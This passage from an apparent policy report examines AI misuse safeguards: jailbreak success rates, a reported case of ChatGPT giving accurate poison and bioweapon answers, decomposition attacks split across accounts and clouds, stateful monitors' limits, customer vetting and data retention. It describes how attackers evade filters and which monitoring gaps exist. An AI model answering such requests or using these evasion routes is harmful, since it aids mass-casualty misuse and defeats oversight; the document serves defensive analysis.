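Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-prompt rate, 2.2%, but its rate rose to 11.2% in conversations. GPT-5.4's rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.1% to 73.4%. A host that compared only single-prompt rates would judge Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 almost equally safe, even though conversational attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

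Conversation did not always help the attacker. All three Amazon Nova models failed less often against the longer attacks, Nova Lite by 34.7 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in conversation was 44.8 points lower with reasoning on than with it off. A customer who chose the non-reasoning version to save time might not realise how much weaker its refusals were.

Conley and Chang aimed to measure the models themselves, not finished products with system prompts (standing instructions from the application's developer) and content filters. Their figures are therefore relevant to how much a platform's filter would have to catch, but don't show how much it would catch. They also give no rate for weapons of mass destruction. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, and the failures on single prompts were concentrated in areas such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

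Press coverage in July blurred this distinction. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) followed its headline with the claim that attack success rates "hit 88%", but that was one model's result across all the harms tested, not just bioweapons. The article also relayed a more relevant finding from the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. If the researchers used the consumer products, they got past the companies' filters as well as the models' refusals. However, information about a weapon can fall well short of uplift, and a success within five turns doesn't establish how often the approach works.

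All these attacks took place within one conversation, where a filter that reads the whole exchange might detect what the attacker is working toward. The filter can't do this if the attacker splits the task into harmless-looking parts and sends them in separate conversations.

### The ChatGPT case

The Wall Street Journal also reported on what appear to have been real ChatGPT users. *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) reports that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons. ChatGPT gave some of them patient answers at a level suited to a high-school student. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

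OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, and that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It also said that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

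The case is strong evidence that refusals failed. The model answered people who, as far as the account shows, had simply asked, and at least some of the answers were accurate enough to alarm specialists.

It is weaker evidence about filters. No filter stopped the answers that the experts reviewed, but the reason is unclear. OpenAI introduced its two-stage biological monitoring that same summer, first with ChatGPT agent in July and then with GPT-5 in August, so some of the exchanges may have taken place on models without it. Others may have involved poisons outside the monitor's scope, or the monitor may have missed them. The repair would be to extend the monitor to more models in the first case, broaden its rules in the second and retrain it in the third.

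OpenAI's statement that it can identify and disrupt such attempts is compatible with the Journal's account, because OpenAI later found the users and removed them. But removing them could not take back the answers, and most of these users were asking about poisons, for which a single recipe may be enough.

The case can't provide a bypass rate because nobody has published how many people asked similar questions and were refused, or how many got an answer without OpenAI noticing. It also doesn't show that anyone made a weapon. Pearl suggests that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, which is a fair point about common poisons but less convincing for the advanced laboratory work that capability thresholds address.

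### Retraining after an attack

Since every system has some jailbreaks, its safety depends partly on how quickly someone blocks them. Anthropic tested a method that uses language models to write many variations on a reported jailbreak, then trains the classifiers on them. It split about 16,000 prompts from its first red-teaming programme into an earlier and a later half. It trained the classifiers on variations of the earlier half and tested them on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

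Retraining on earlier attacks evidently helps against later ones. Among the roughly 8,000 prompts in the later half, successes fell from roughly 880 to about 40. An attacker choosing from those prompts at random would have needed about nine tries per success before the retraining and about 190 afterwards.

The test was easier than the real task, though, because the later prompts came from the same programme, in which participants were attacking the older system and had no chance to study the repaired classifiers and adapt. Anthropic expects some new methods to get round such repairs completely and require different kinds of protection.

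Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but putting it into service could take days. Anthropic says it can often make such adjustments within 1 to 10 days. It expects a new defence could take weeks or months if an attack exposed a fundamental weakness.

The repair also raised the false positive rate on graduate-level biology questions by about a fifth. Anthropic thinks extra training on harmless advanced biology could probably correct this, but a team rushing to close a gap may not have time to do that first. Overblocking can also do harm. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

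### One day in five to ten

In May 2025 Anthropic estimated that a strong public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. It based this expectation on how hard such jailbreaks were to find and how quickly it could fix them, not on a count of days when one had been available.

Simple arithmetic shows what would have to be true. If the gaps don't overlap:

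share of days with a jailbreak available = days each one stays open ÷ days between new ones

If a repair takes 10 days, the system can tolerate a new public jailbreak only once every 50 to 100 days, and if it takes one day, once every 5 to 10 days. A single jailbreak that took 60 days to fix, about a sixth of the year, would use up most of a year's allowance. Repair time is counted from when the jailbreak becomes public, so it includes any delay before Anthropic notices.

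Anthropic had reasons to expect long intervals between jailbreaks. It paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or about $520 an hour for someone who took 50 hours to find one. This gave people a reason to report jailbreaks privately instead of posting them. Anthropic also hired companies to watch public forums and black markets. If jailbreaks proved much more common than expected, it thought it would very likely notice and could consider more costly measures.

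The protection the estimate implies depends on how an attacker uses the days when a jailbreak works. A 90-day project would include 9 to 18 such days, which is plenty of time to ask dozens of questions prepared in advance. Those days help much less if an experiment fails when no jailbreak works and the novice needs to know why before continuing.

The estimate also leaves out jailbreaks that stay private. Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would find or buy one and keep using it, since the attacker would have to discover it well before the bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks publicly. This argument is persuasive if only a few jailbreaks exist, because everyone will tend to find the same ones. But the UK AI Security Institute still found other universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after each round of fixes, which suggests there are more than a few, at least for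 cyberattacks. If many different jailbreaks exist, fixing the reported ones may not affect the one an attacker is using.

A host can't apply Anthropic's estimate to its own filter unless it has similar ways to find jailbreaks and retrain the filter. If a filter stays fixed after the model's release, as Google's adjustable filters do, a published jailbreak could keep working for as long as the model is on sale.

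## Harm split across many requests

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers elsewhere, for instance on their own computer. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, a decomposition attack may not include any request that a good enough safeguard would block.

### Why a better filter does not help

Suppose a harmful task requires the answers to three questions, A, B and C, and anyone with all three answers can complete it. People also ask these questions for ordinary reasons. A student asks A for a course, an engineer asks B for work, and a hobbyist asks C out of curiosity. The attacker asks all three, each in a new conversation.

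A filter that judges each request alone must treat the attacker's request for A the same as the student's, because the two may be identical word for word. Allowing all three parts gives the attacker everything, while blocking C also blocks the hobbyist. Even a perfect classifier would correctly rate the request for A as harmless, because the danger comes from one person holding all three answers, which can't be seen from any single request.

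Better detection within one interaction therefore solves a different problem. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Such a probe could help a host catch someone who attempts the whole task in one session, but it would have nothing to flag in a session that contained only A.

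The model's own refusals have the same limit, because the model also works only from the current conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, a phishing kit and a simple incendiary weapon. The average success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a separate session. The models also refused less often when the parts were more separated.

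Splitting the task made little difference for two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The tasks were also much easier than those that capability thresholds describe, and an attempt counted as a success if it produced half of the required components. Still, refusal training and a filter on single requests can both miss harm that is split across requests, so neither can make up for the other in these cases.

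### Judging requests together

Stateful monitoring evaluates a request together with earlier ones. Isak and Dressman propose a simple version, in which experts list the components of each harmful task and the monitor records which ones a user has obtained. The monitor flags the user once they have obtained a set share of a task's components. In our example, it could allow A and B and then block C. Asking for A twice would add nothing to the record.

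Monitoring across requests works only if the monitor groups requests correctly. If it splits one attacker's requests across several histories, each contains only a harmless part and the attack succeeds. It may also merge requests from unrelated users, such as a student, an engineer and a hobbyist, into one history that looks like an attack, and block someone innocent.

A host that keeps a separate history for each account risks splitting up the requests of an attacker who has several accounts. It can also mix unrelated people's requests in one history, since a tutoring company may send thousands of students' questions through one account. Requests A, B and C could all come from that account in an afternoon with no attacker involved.

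Request history does help when the requests are grouped correctly. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a set of 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong. They had a weak model split up each question, send the parts to a stronger model and work out an answer from the replies.

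GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decomposition reached 46.0% and the best jailbreak 46.7%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out laboratory work. The gains were smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions when asked directly.

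The parts of decomposed questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta's Llama Guard classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

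The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. With a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller, specially trained classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both models produced many more false positives when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic. The test also assumed that the provider could trace every request to the right user.

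### Identical traffic, harmful or harmless

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* and asked how well any monitor could do against an attacker whose accounts the service cannot connect.

They gave an imaginary "ideal defender" every advantage the service's own traffic could provide. It has the complete history of requests from all users and knows exactly which requests the service can link to one another. It has unlimited computing power and can know which part of a harmful task each request would supply. It can observe everything except who combines the answers after they leave the service.

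Suppose requests for A, B and C arrive from three accounts with no visible connection. The accounts could all belong to one attacker, or they could belong to the student, the engineer and the hobbyist. The prompts, account details and timing are the same in both cases, so the defender has to make the same decisions. If it releases all three answers, the attack succeeds in the first case, and if it blocks one, it blocks an innocent person in the second.

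Sun and colleagues prove that further analysis of the same traffic can't get around this. Draft answers, classifier scores and the model's internal calculations all come from those requests, so they would also be the same in both worlds. An output filter could still make an answer less useful, but it couldn't identify who will combine that answer with others.

The defender can still stop attacks, at a cost. Suppose that 50 harmless users ask for A, 20 for B and 10 for C, all from new accounts. The cheapest way to stop the attacker is to block every request for C, which also blocks 10 harmless users. If the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to block C at all, it blocks five harmless users on average and the attacker succeeds half the time. In general, the lowest attack success rate the defender can achieve is:

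attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*

Here *B* is the average number of harmless requests blocked, and *D* is the number the defender would have to block to stop every attack. In this example, *D* is 10. If *B* is at least *D*, the success rate is zero.

In the data Sun and colleagues collected, *D* was 1,998 out of 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. If the defender could block only 1% of the harmless requests, about 114, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 94%. No monitor limited to the same information could achieve a lower rate under these conditions.

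A defender can block far fewer harmless requests if harmless users are recognisable. Suppose the requests for C usually come from the same few laboratories, which have been asking for it for years, while the attacker uses a new account. The defender can then let the laboratories through and block the new account. In the most favourable grouping Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every attack while blocking only about 0.8% of the harmless requests. Most groupings helped much less. Across 800 randomly sampled groupings, the median attack success rate was still 80% under a simple rule against unfamiliar accounts that was allowed to block 1% of harmless requests.

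A cloud platform with long-standing business customers may be closer to the favourable case than an anonymous chatbot is. But the burden would fall on new customers, because a start-up making its first request looks just like an attacker's new account. The favourable result also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each part. Sun and colleagues show that the advantage disappears if attackers can keep trying.

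### Ten policies and 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark from synthetic cyberattack programming tasks, which they ran only in a sandbox, to see how real monitors compare with this ideal. Models refused each task when asked for it outright but supplied its parts when asked for them separately. Automated tests confirmed that the parts worked when combined.

The main collection has 91 tasks with 365 parts, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A harmless request counted as a match only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's. The researchers used most of the tasks to train and adjust the monitors and kept 21 for the final evaluation. They also tested the monitors on 23 tasks from families not used in training or adjustment.

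To be acceptable, a policy could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies stayed within both limits while reliably stopping attacks. On the main evaluation, with one try per part, they performed as follows:

| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
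| Four monitors, including one that clusters similar requests | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Monitor that judges a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | Yes |
| Three other monitors | 93.9–94.6% | 1.32–1.42% | No |
| Perfect knowledge of the parts, one history for all users | 0% | 22.3% | No |

A host could not run the last policy, because it relied on the researchers' own record of which request supplied which part. It stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. When it kept a separate history for each group of linked requests, it blocked none of the harmless ones, but attackers who used new identities always succeeded. A reference monitor that also had information on who was combining the answers, which the other monitors lacked, stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

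Adjusting the monitors' thresholds didn't solve the problem. Even when the researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor with hindsight, the lowest attack success rate on the unfamiliar task families was 96.3% when a monitor could block 1% of matched requests, and 60.3% when it could block 10%.

Two limitations affect how far a host should rely on the benchmark. Four of the monitors used the same small language model as a judge, and a stronger judge might recognise the parts better. More importantly, the researchers rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so the wording couldn't reveal which requests were the attacker's. This is a fair test of what a monitor can do when an attacker leaves no clues, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers manage that.

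### How false blocks add up

The two limits apply to different groups of users, so the overall rate of false blocks depends on how common each group is. Sun and colleagues calculate it as:

overall rate = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Here *s* is the share of harmless traffic that asks for the same things as the parts of a harmful task, *m* is the share of those requests that the monitor blocks, and *u* is the share of other harmless requests that it blocks. Suppose that 2% of a host's harmless traffic resembles task parts and the monitor blocks exactly as much as the limits allow:

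0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.51%

Out of 10 million harmless requests, the monitor would block 51,000. Only 2,000 of these would resemble parts of a harmful task, and the other 49,000 would be unrelated to one.

The overall rate can also make a harsh policy look mild. The policy with perfect knowledge of the parts blocked 22.3% of matched requests and no unrelated ones. With the same traffic, it would block about 44,700 harmless requests, fewer than a monitor that reached both limits. But all of them would come from the 200,000 requests that resemble task parts. If the task were biological, most of the people blocked would probably be working scientists.

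A host might accept blocking more than 1% of harmless requests to prevent a mass-casualty attack, especially if it could exempt vetted laboratories. The researchers chose the 1% limit, and safety frameworks don't set one. But no host has perfect knowledge of the parts an attack is split into, and real monitors need to block far more harmless requests. On unfamiliar tasks, a monitor that kept a running summary cut attack success to 2.5%, but it blocked 64.7% of the matched harmless requests.

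### Where stateful monitoring works

Stateful monitoring does better when the parts of an attack resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary traffic. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cyberattack tasks split among AI agents on different accounts. Its monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model checks whether its requests, taken together, belong to one attack. The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

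With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 55% at the same false positive rate. The advantage was modest and shrank as harmless traffic grew. A large cloud platform would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, even if the attacker had already received answers to others.

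Sun and colleagues adapted the same design, and in their own test it blocked nothing within the limits. The difference in traffic probably explains much of this result. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, so related parts could stand out, whereas Sun and colleagues added many harmless requests for exactly the same parts. A host would have to find out which kind of traffic it has, which could differ between biology and programming.

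The task is easier still when the whole attack takes place in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, some containing decomposition attacks. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of these attacks, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%. Both were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, while Sun and colleagues allowed a monitor to block only 1% of matched requests.

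The timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attacker's goal was complete. The monitors that judged the agent's actions did this in only 33–50% of harmful conversations. Most of the other flags came too early.

When a safeguard is required, an early flag is less worrying than a late one because it can still prevent the harm. But an early flag may rest on weak evidence. Many of the early flags the researchers inspected concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, so a host that suspended customers at that point could disrupt a lot of legitimate work.

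Research on a different kind of misuse suggests why large platforms struggle to detect harm split across many requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines campaigns that use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy of it. These campaigns are hard to spot because ordinary users also act in groups. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company testing a model from ten accounts can look just like someone copying it. A monitor can therefore detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users.

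Khilar's best monitor caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of the weeks tested, while monitors that examined accounts separately caught almost none. But when the campaign controlled 2.5% or less of the accounts, no monitor was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. These campaigns sent about 1,640 requests a week. A novice seeking help with a weapon might need only dozens of requests over several weeks, which would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

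### Several accounts or several clouds

A host's knowledge of its customers may be more useful than a better classifier, because no one can tell from the requests alone who will combine the answers. The way the attacker spreads the task determines which requests the host and the developer can each link.

| Where one person sends the parts | What the host could connect | What the developer could connect |
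|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations on one account | All the parts, if it keeps the traffic | All the parts, if it receives the traffic with an account label |
| Several accounts on one cloud | Accounts with shared payment, contact or network details | Similar requests, usually without those account details |
| Several developers' models on one cloud | All the parts, if it monitors every model | Only the part sent to its own model |
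| One developer's model on several clouds | Only the part sent through its own cloud | All the parts, if every host shares its traffic and enough account information |
| Different models on different clouds | Only its own part | Only its own part |

The host's clearest advantage is that it can compare requests to models from competing developers. If somebody asks Claude for A, an OpenAI model for B and an open model for C, all on the same cloud, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would see all three requests. The host could see them all, but only if it monitored all three models. On Bedrock, AWS exempts the gpt-oss models from its retention of flagged traffic, so a request to one of them for C could be missing from the records.

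When someone splits a harmful task across several clouds that offer the same model, the model's developer is better placed than any one host to detect it, but only if the hosts share their traffic. Anthropic may be able to compare flagged requests on Microsoft Foundry with those on its own service, but AWS no longer shares the Claude traffic it retains. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that if someone splits a task between Foundry and AWS's Bedrock, each company involved may have only part of the record.

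People who misuse models do spread their activity in these ways. Khilar cites a 2026 Anthropic report about roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy its models, and a US government advisory about large copying campaigns that automatically switch to other routes of access. These campaigns are much larger than a novice's project, but a novice would need only a few accounts.

Evidence about accounts and evidence about content are more useful together. When Khilar gave a monitor 30% of the accounts in a copying campaign, it found 96–100% of them by looking for similar requests, but the test used thresholds and a campaign size that a real provider wouldn't know. A host that connected a few accounts through payment details might use the same approach to find others. Identity checks would make those first connections easier to find and make it more costly to open many accounts.

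When the requests come through a customer's application, the business that runs it may be the only one able to tell its end users apart, and it would need to know which combinations of requests are dangerous to spot the harm. No host or developer can monitor requests to an open model that the attacker runs on their own computer. If such a model can supply two of three parts, the host receives only the request for the third.

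### Anthropic's view that this route is unlikely

Anthropic considered this kind of attack in its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It thought an attacker was unlikely to gain significant uplift by asking about seemingly benign topics, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts.

This could be consistent with the proof by Sun and colleagues, which concerns tasks whose parts are all permissible. If a biological attack requires at least one step that few harmless users ask about, a classifier can block that step for everyone, no matter who is asking or how many accounts they have. In the formula above, *D* would be small.

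This is plausible for biological weapons. Anthropic's classifiers already block many questions that could have legitimate uses, and its exemptions for vetted users make such a broad rule less disruptive. This approach avoids the problem of grouping requests, but it produces more false positives and narrows the range of biology that everyone else can ask about.

The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, where many of the parts are ordinary programming or network administration. In a case Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions (Brown et al., 2026) and banned the accounts involved. Stateful review worked, but only after the attackers had used the model. The classifiers on Claude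 Opus 4 covered biological weapons, so the case doesn't show that the classifiers failed.

The 2025 benchmark doesn't refute Anthropic's view of biology either. Decomposition worked well against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic released that model before it deployed the classifiers. The best evidence for Anthropic's view is the classifiers' perfect score on material from its internal planning trial, but someone who is only asking a model for help with a plan has no reason to split up the questions.

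A more direct test would give people without expertise a harmful biological project and let them use only the answers the classifiers allow, across as many accounts as they like. Experts could then compare the resulting plans with those of a second group that had only internet search. If the first group's plans were no better, that would be good evidence for Anthropic's view, at least for the threats tested.

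## Usage policies, customer vetting and abuse monitoring

Hosts and developers can't tell from harmless-looking requests who will combine the answers, so they also try to control who uses a model and what they do with it. They set usage policies on what customers may do and vet customers before giving them access. They also monitor customers' requests for abuse, and may respond with a warning, a suspension or a report to the police.

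Customer vetting is the only one of the three measures that can reliably prevent the first harmful answer, because a rejected applicant never reaches the model. Abuse monitoring mostly limits later answers, and a usage policy can only deter people or justify action against them.

### What a contract can deter

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security professionals fewer refusals, has unusually strict terms. OpenAI permits only authorised, defensive work and requires customers to report suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result, the customer must cover the cost, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

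A bank would take that clause seriously and guard its credentials, but the clause wouldn't deter someone planning a mass killing or a thief using the bank's credentials, who never agreed to the terms. The contract therefore works best against carelessness and ordinary misconduct, and adds little protection against the attackers that capability thresholds are meant to address.

The threat of a police report is also uncertain. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but OpenAI decides for itself whether to report conversations about weapons. It did not notify the authorities about the ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons.

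### Vetting step by step

OpenAI first verifies applicants' identities. Applicants show a government ID and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, go through know-your-customer checks like those banks use. These checks make it harder for a banned person to return under another name, but they reveal little about intent, so a would-be attacker with no record could pass.

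The developer then vets the organisation. Anthropic manually reviews customers before exempting them from its biological classifiers, checking whether they are legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how well they protect information. OpenAI asks applicants about their security work and considers how much they could strengthen cyber defence more widely.

Applicants must also explain what they want the model for. OpenAI approves particular kinds of work, such as analysing malware or testing a network with its owner's permission. Applicants guarantee that their explanations are true, but the guarantee doesn't verify them. A model can't always check for permission later either, because a request to probe a network may look the same whether or not the owner agreed.

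Vetting a customer achieves little if somebody else can log in as them. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login key held on a physical device. Members who don't comply return to standard access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gave organisations the easier option of attesting that their own login systems resisted phishing. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. Customers using that model must also specify the network addresses they will connect from, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

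OpenAI's approval covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, and paying does not guarantee it. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for their own users. If customers comply, this rule keeps unvetted people from reaching the less restricted model through a vetted company's application.

Checks continue after approval. Customers must tell OpenAI if their circumstances change, and OpenAI can demand more documents or suspend access without a refund. Anthropic monitors how exempt customers use its models and pays outside firms to look for leaked API keys (the codes that let a program use a customer's account), especially those of exempt organisations.

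OpenAI shows the effect of customer approval by comparing responses to a request to demonstrate a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote one but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, offered to a smaller group, also prepared the live test. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, so vetting and monitoring had partly replaced refusal training.

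At OpenAI, customer vetting has not replaced all other safeguards. Customers with trusted access to GPT-5.5 still face blocks on credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI runs additional automated safeguards on the specialised cyber models it offers through its API, including GPT-6 Cyber.

### Restricted models on cloud platforms

Cloud platforms have their own access procedures for restricted models. In April 2026, AWS offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations on an initial allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic and AWS gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations in total were getting access to the model,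 and contrasted this with OpenAI's wider, tiered programme.

Customers who want to use GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock must first be admitted to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and then request access through their AWS account team, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. AWS does not allow customers to fine-tune the model, which rules out one way of removing its remaining refusals.

A second gate adds protection only if it checks something the first does not. AWS may know about an account's payment history or past fraud, which OpenAI might not. But AWS's instructions for this model don't describe a separate check of the customer's purpose or security, so OpenAI appears to do most of the vetting.

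Most models are much easier to access. AWS grants access to Bedrock models automatically, although customers must submit a form before using Anthropic's models for the first time. If a company submits the form through its management account, the approval also covers its other accounts. Microsoft lets any Azure customer use most of the models it sells without registering. Customers have to register only if they want to use a model Microsoft has designated as "Limited Access" or to modify the guardrails or abuse monitoring.

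A host can also revoke access to a model after releasing it. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched on Bedrock, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access. InfoQ reported that Anthropic cited a US government export control directive, not misuse. Fable 5 later returned to general sale. Being able to request a withdrawal at such short notice would also be useful to a developer if someone found a serious weakness in a model's safeguards.

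### Finding the person behind a business account

Vetting an account holder doesn't identify the people who use its application. Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students and one of them keeps asking for help with a biological weapon. A developer that sees only the company's account must either tolerate the student or cut off everyone.

OpenAI addresses this problem with a safety identifier, a code that the customer attaches to each request. The code stays the same for each student but doesn't reveal who they are. If OpenAI becomes suspicious of a student's requests, it can delay the start of an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the student has broken its policies, it can block that code from its models without affecting the other 49,999 students.

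If a business doesn't send OpenAI identifiers for its individual users and repeatedly triggers the biological safeguards, it first gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation from the model. The delay gives an honest company time to find the user responsible, but it also gives a malicious one a week's notice. OpenAI may still stop individual requests during that time.

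The identifiers depend heavily on the customer. OpenAI recommends them but doesn't require them, and the customer must stop a blocked user from opening a new account. The identifiers don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's interfaces, so a company that forgets to send the same identifier through each interface splits a student's history. A dishonest company could invent a new identifier for every request. OpenAI's main remedy for that is its threat to cut off the whole organisation.

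The system does not appear to work for models bought through Bedrock. According to OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS runs its own version of the interface, and requests do not pass through OpenAI's. OpenAI lists "Safety" among the features that AWS supports or is expected to support, but doesn't mention safety identifiers there or in its more detailed feature comparison. When AWS suspects abuse, it emails the account's registered address and may suspend the customer's access to a model or to all of Bedrock. AWS doesn't describe a way to block a single end user.

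Microsoft has something closer. It lets businesses attach information about the end user to a request, but the purpose is to make alerts in Defender for Cloud, its security product, more useful. That could help the tutoring company find the student. However, Microsoft's description of its own abuse monitoring mentions throttling or suspending the account or subscription, not blocking an end user.

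A developer therefore can't assume that a cloud host will enforce policies against individual users as the developer does on its own service. The host would need to support user identifiers, use them in its monitoring and act on them. For a model at a capability threshold, the host should probably also require any business that serves the public to supply them.

### Privacy and the need to keep records

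Monitoring across requests requires records of what people asked, but banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an AI company keep those records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It lets approved customers exclude their prompts and answers from these logs, and makes those customers responsible for ensuring their users follow its policies.

Microsoft also lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review. If its automated checks then suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again.

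Anthropic adopted a stricter policy in June 2026, requiring at least 30 days' data retention on every platform for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, to help detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts.

AWS enforces this requirement by normally limiting Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to customers who select a setting that lets AWS retain their prompts and answers and have staff review them. If customers select zero retention instead, AWS rejects their requests to those models. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remain available without retention, and AWS doesn't start storing their traffic when a customer accepts review for Fable.

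Customers objected to the 30-day rule. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that regulated companies had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted its internal use of them. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system for monitoring patterns without retaining customers' data. Axios contrasted this system with Anthropic's policy in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic announced a similar system within weeks.

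OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's checks for zero-retention customers previously assessed each interaction alone. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, keeps records of these interactions on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated checks can compare them. If the checks find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the prompts or answers. It can use that information to decide whether to restrict the customer.

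Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems flag possible attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go directly to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

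| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are kept | Whose staff can review them | Can checks compare the content of separate requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's | Yes |
| OpenAI's zero retention without the new system | Nowhere | Nobody's at OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | On infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's | Yes |
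| Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, standard terms | With AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS's | Yes |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's | Yes |
| Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring | Not stored for abuse monitoring | Nobody's at Microsoft | Microsoft describes only checks made as each request is processed |

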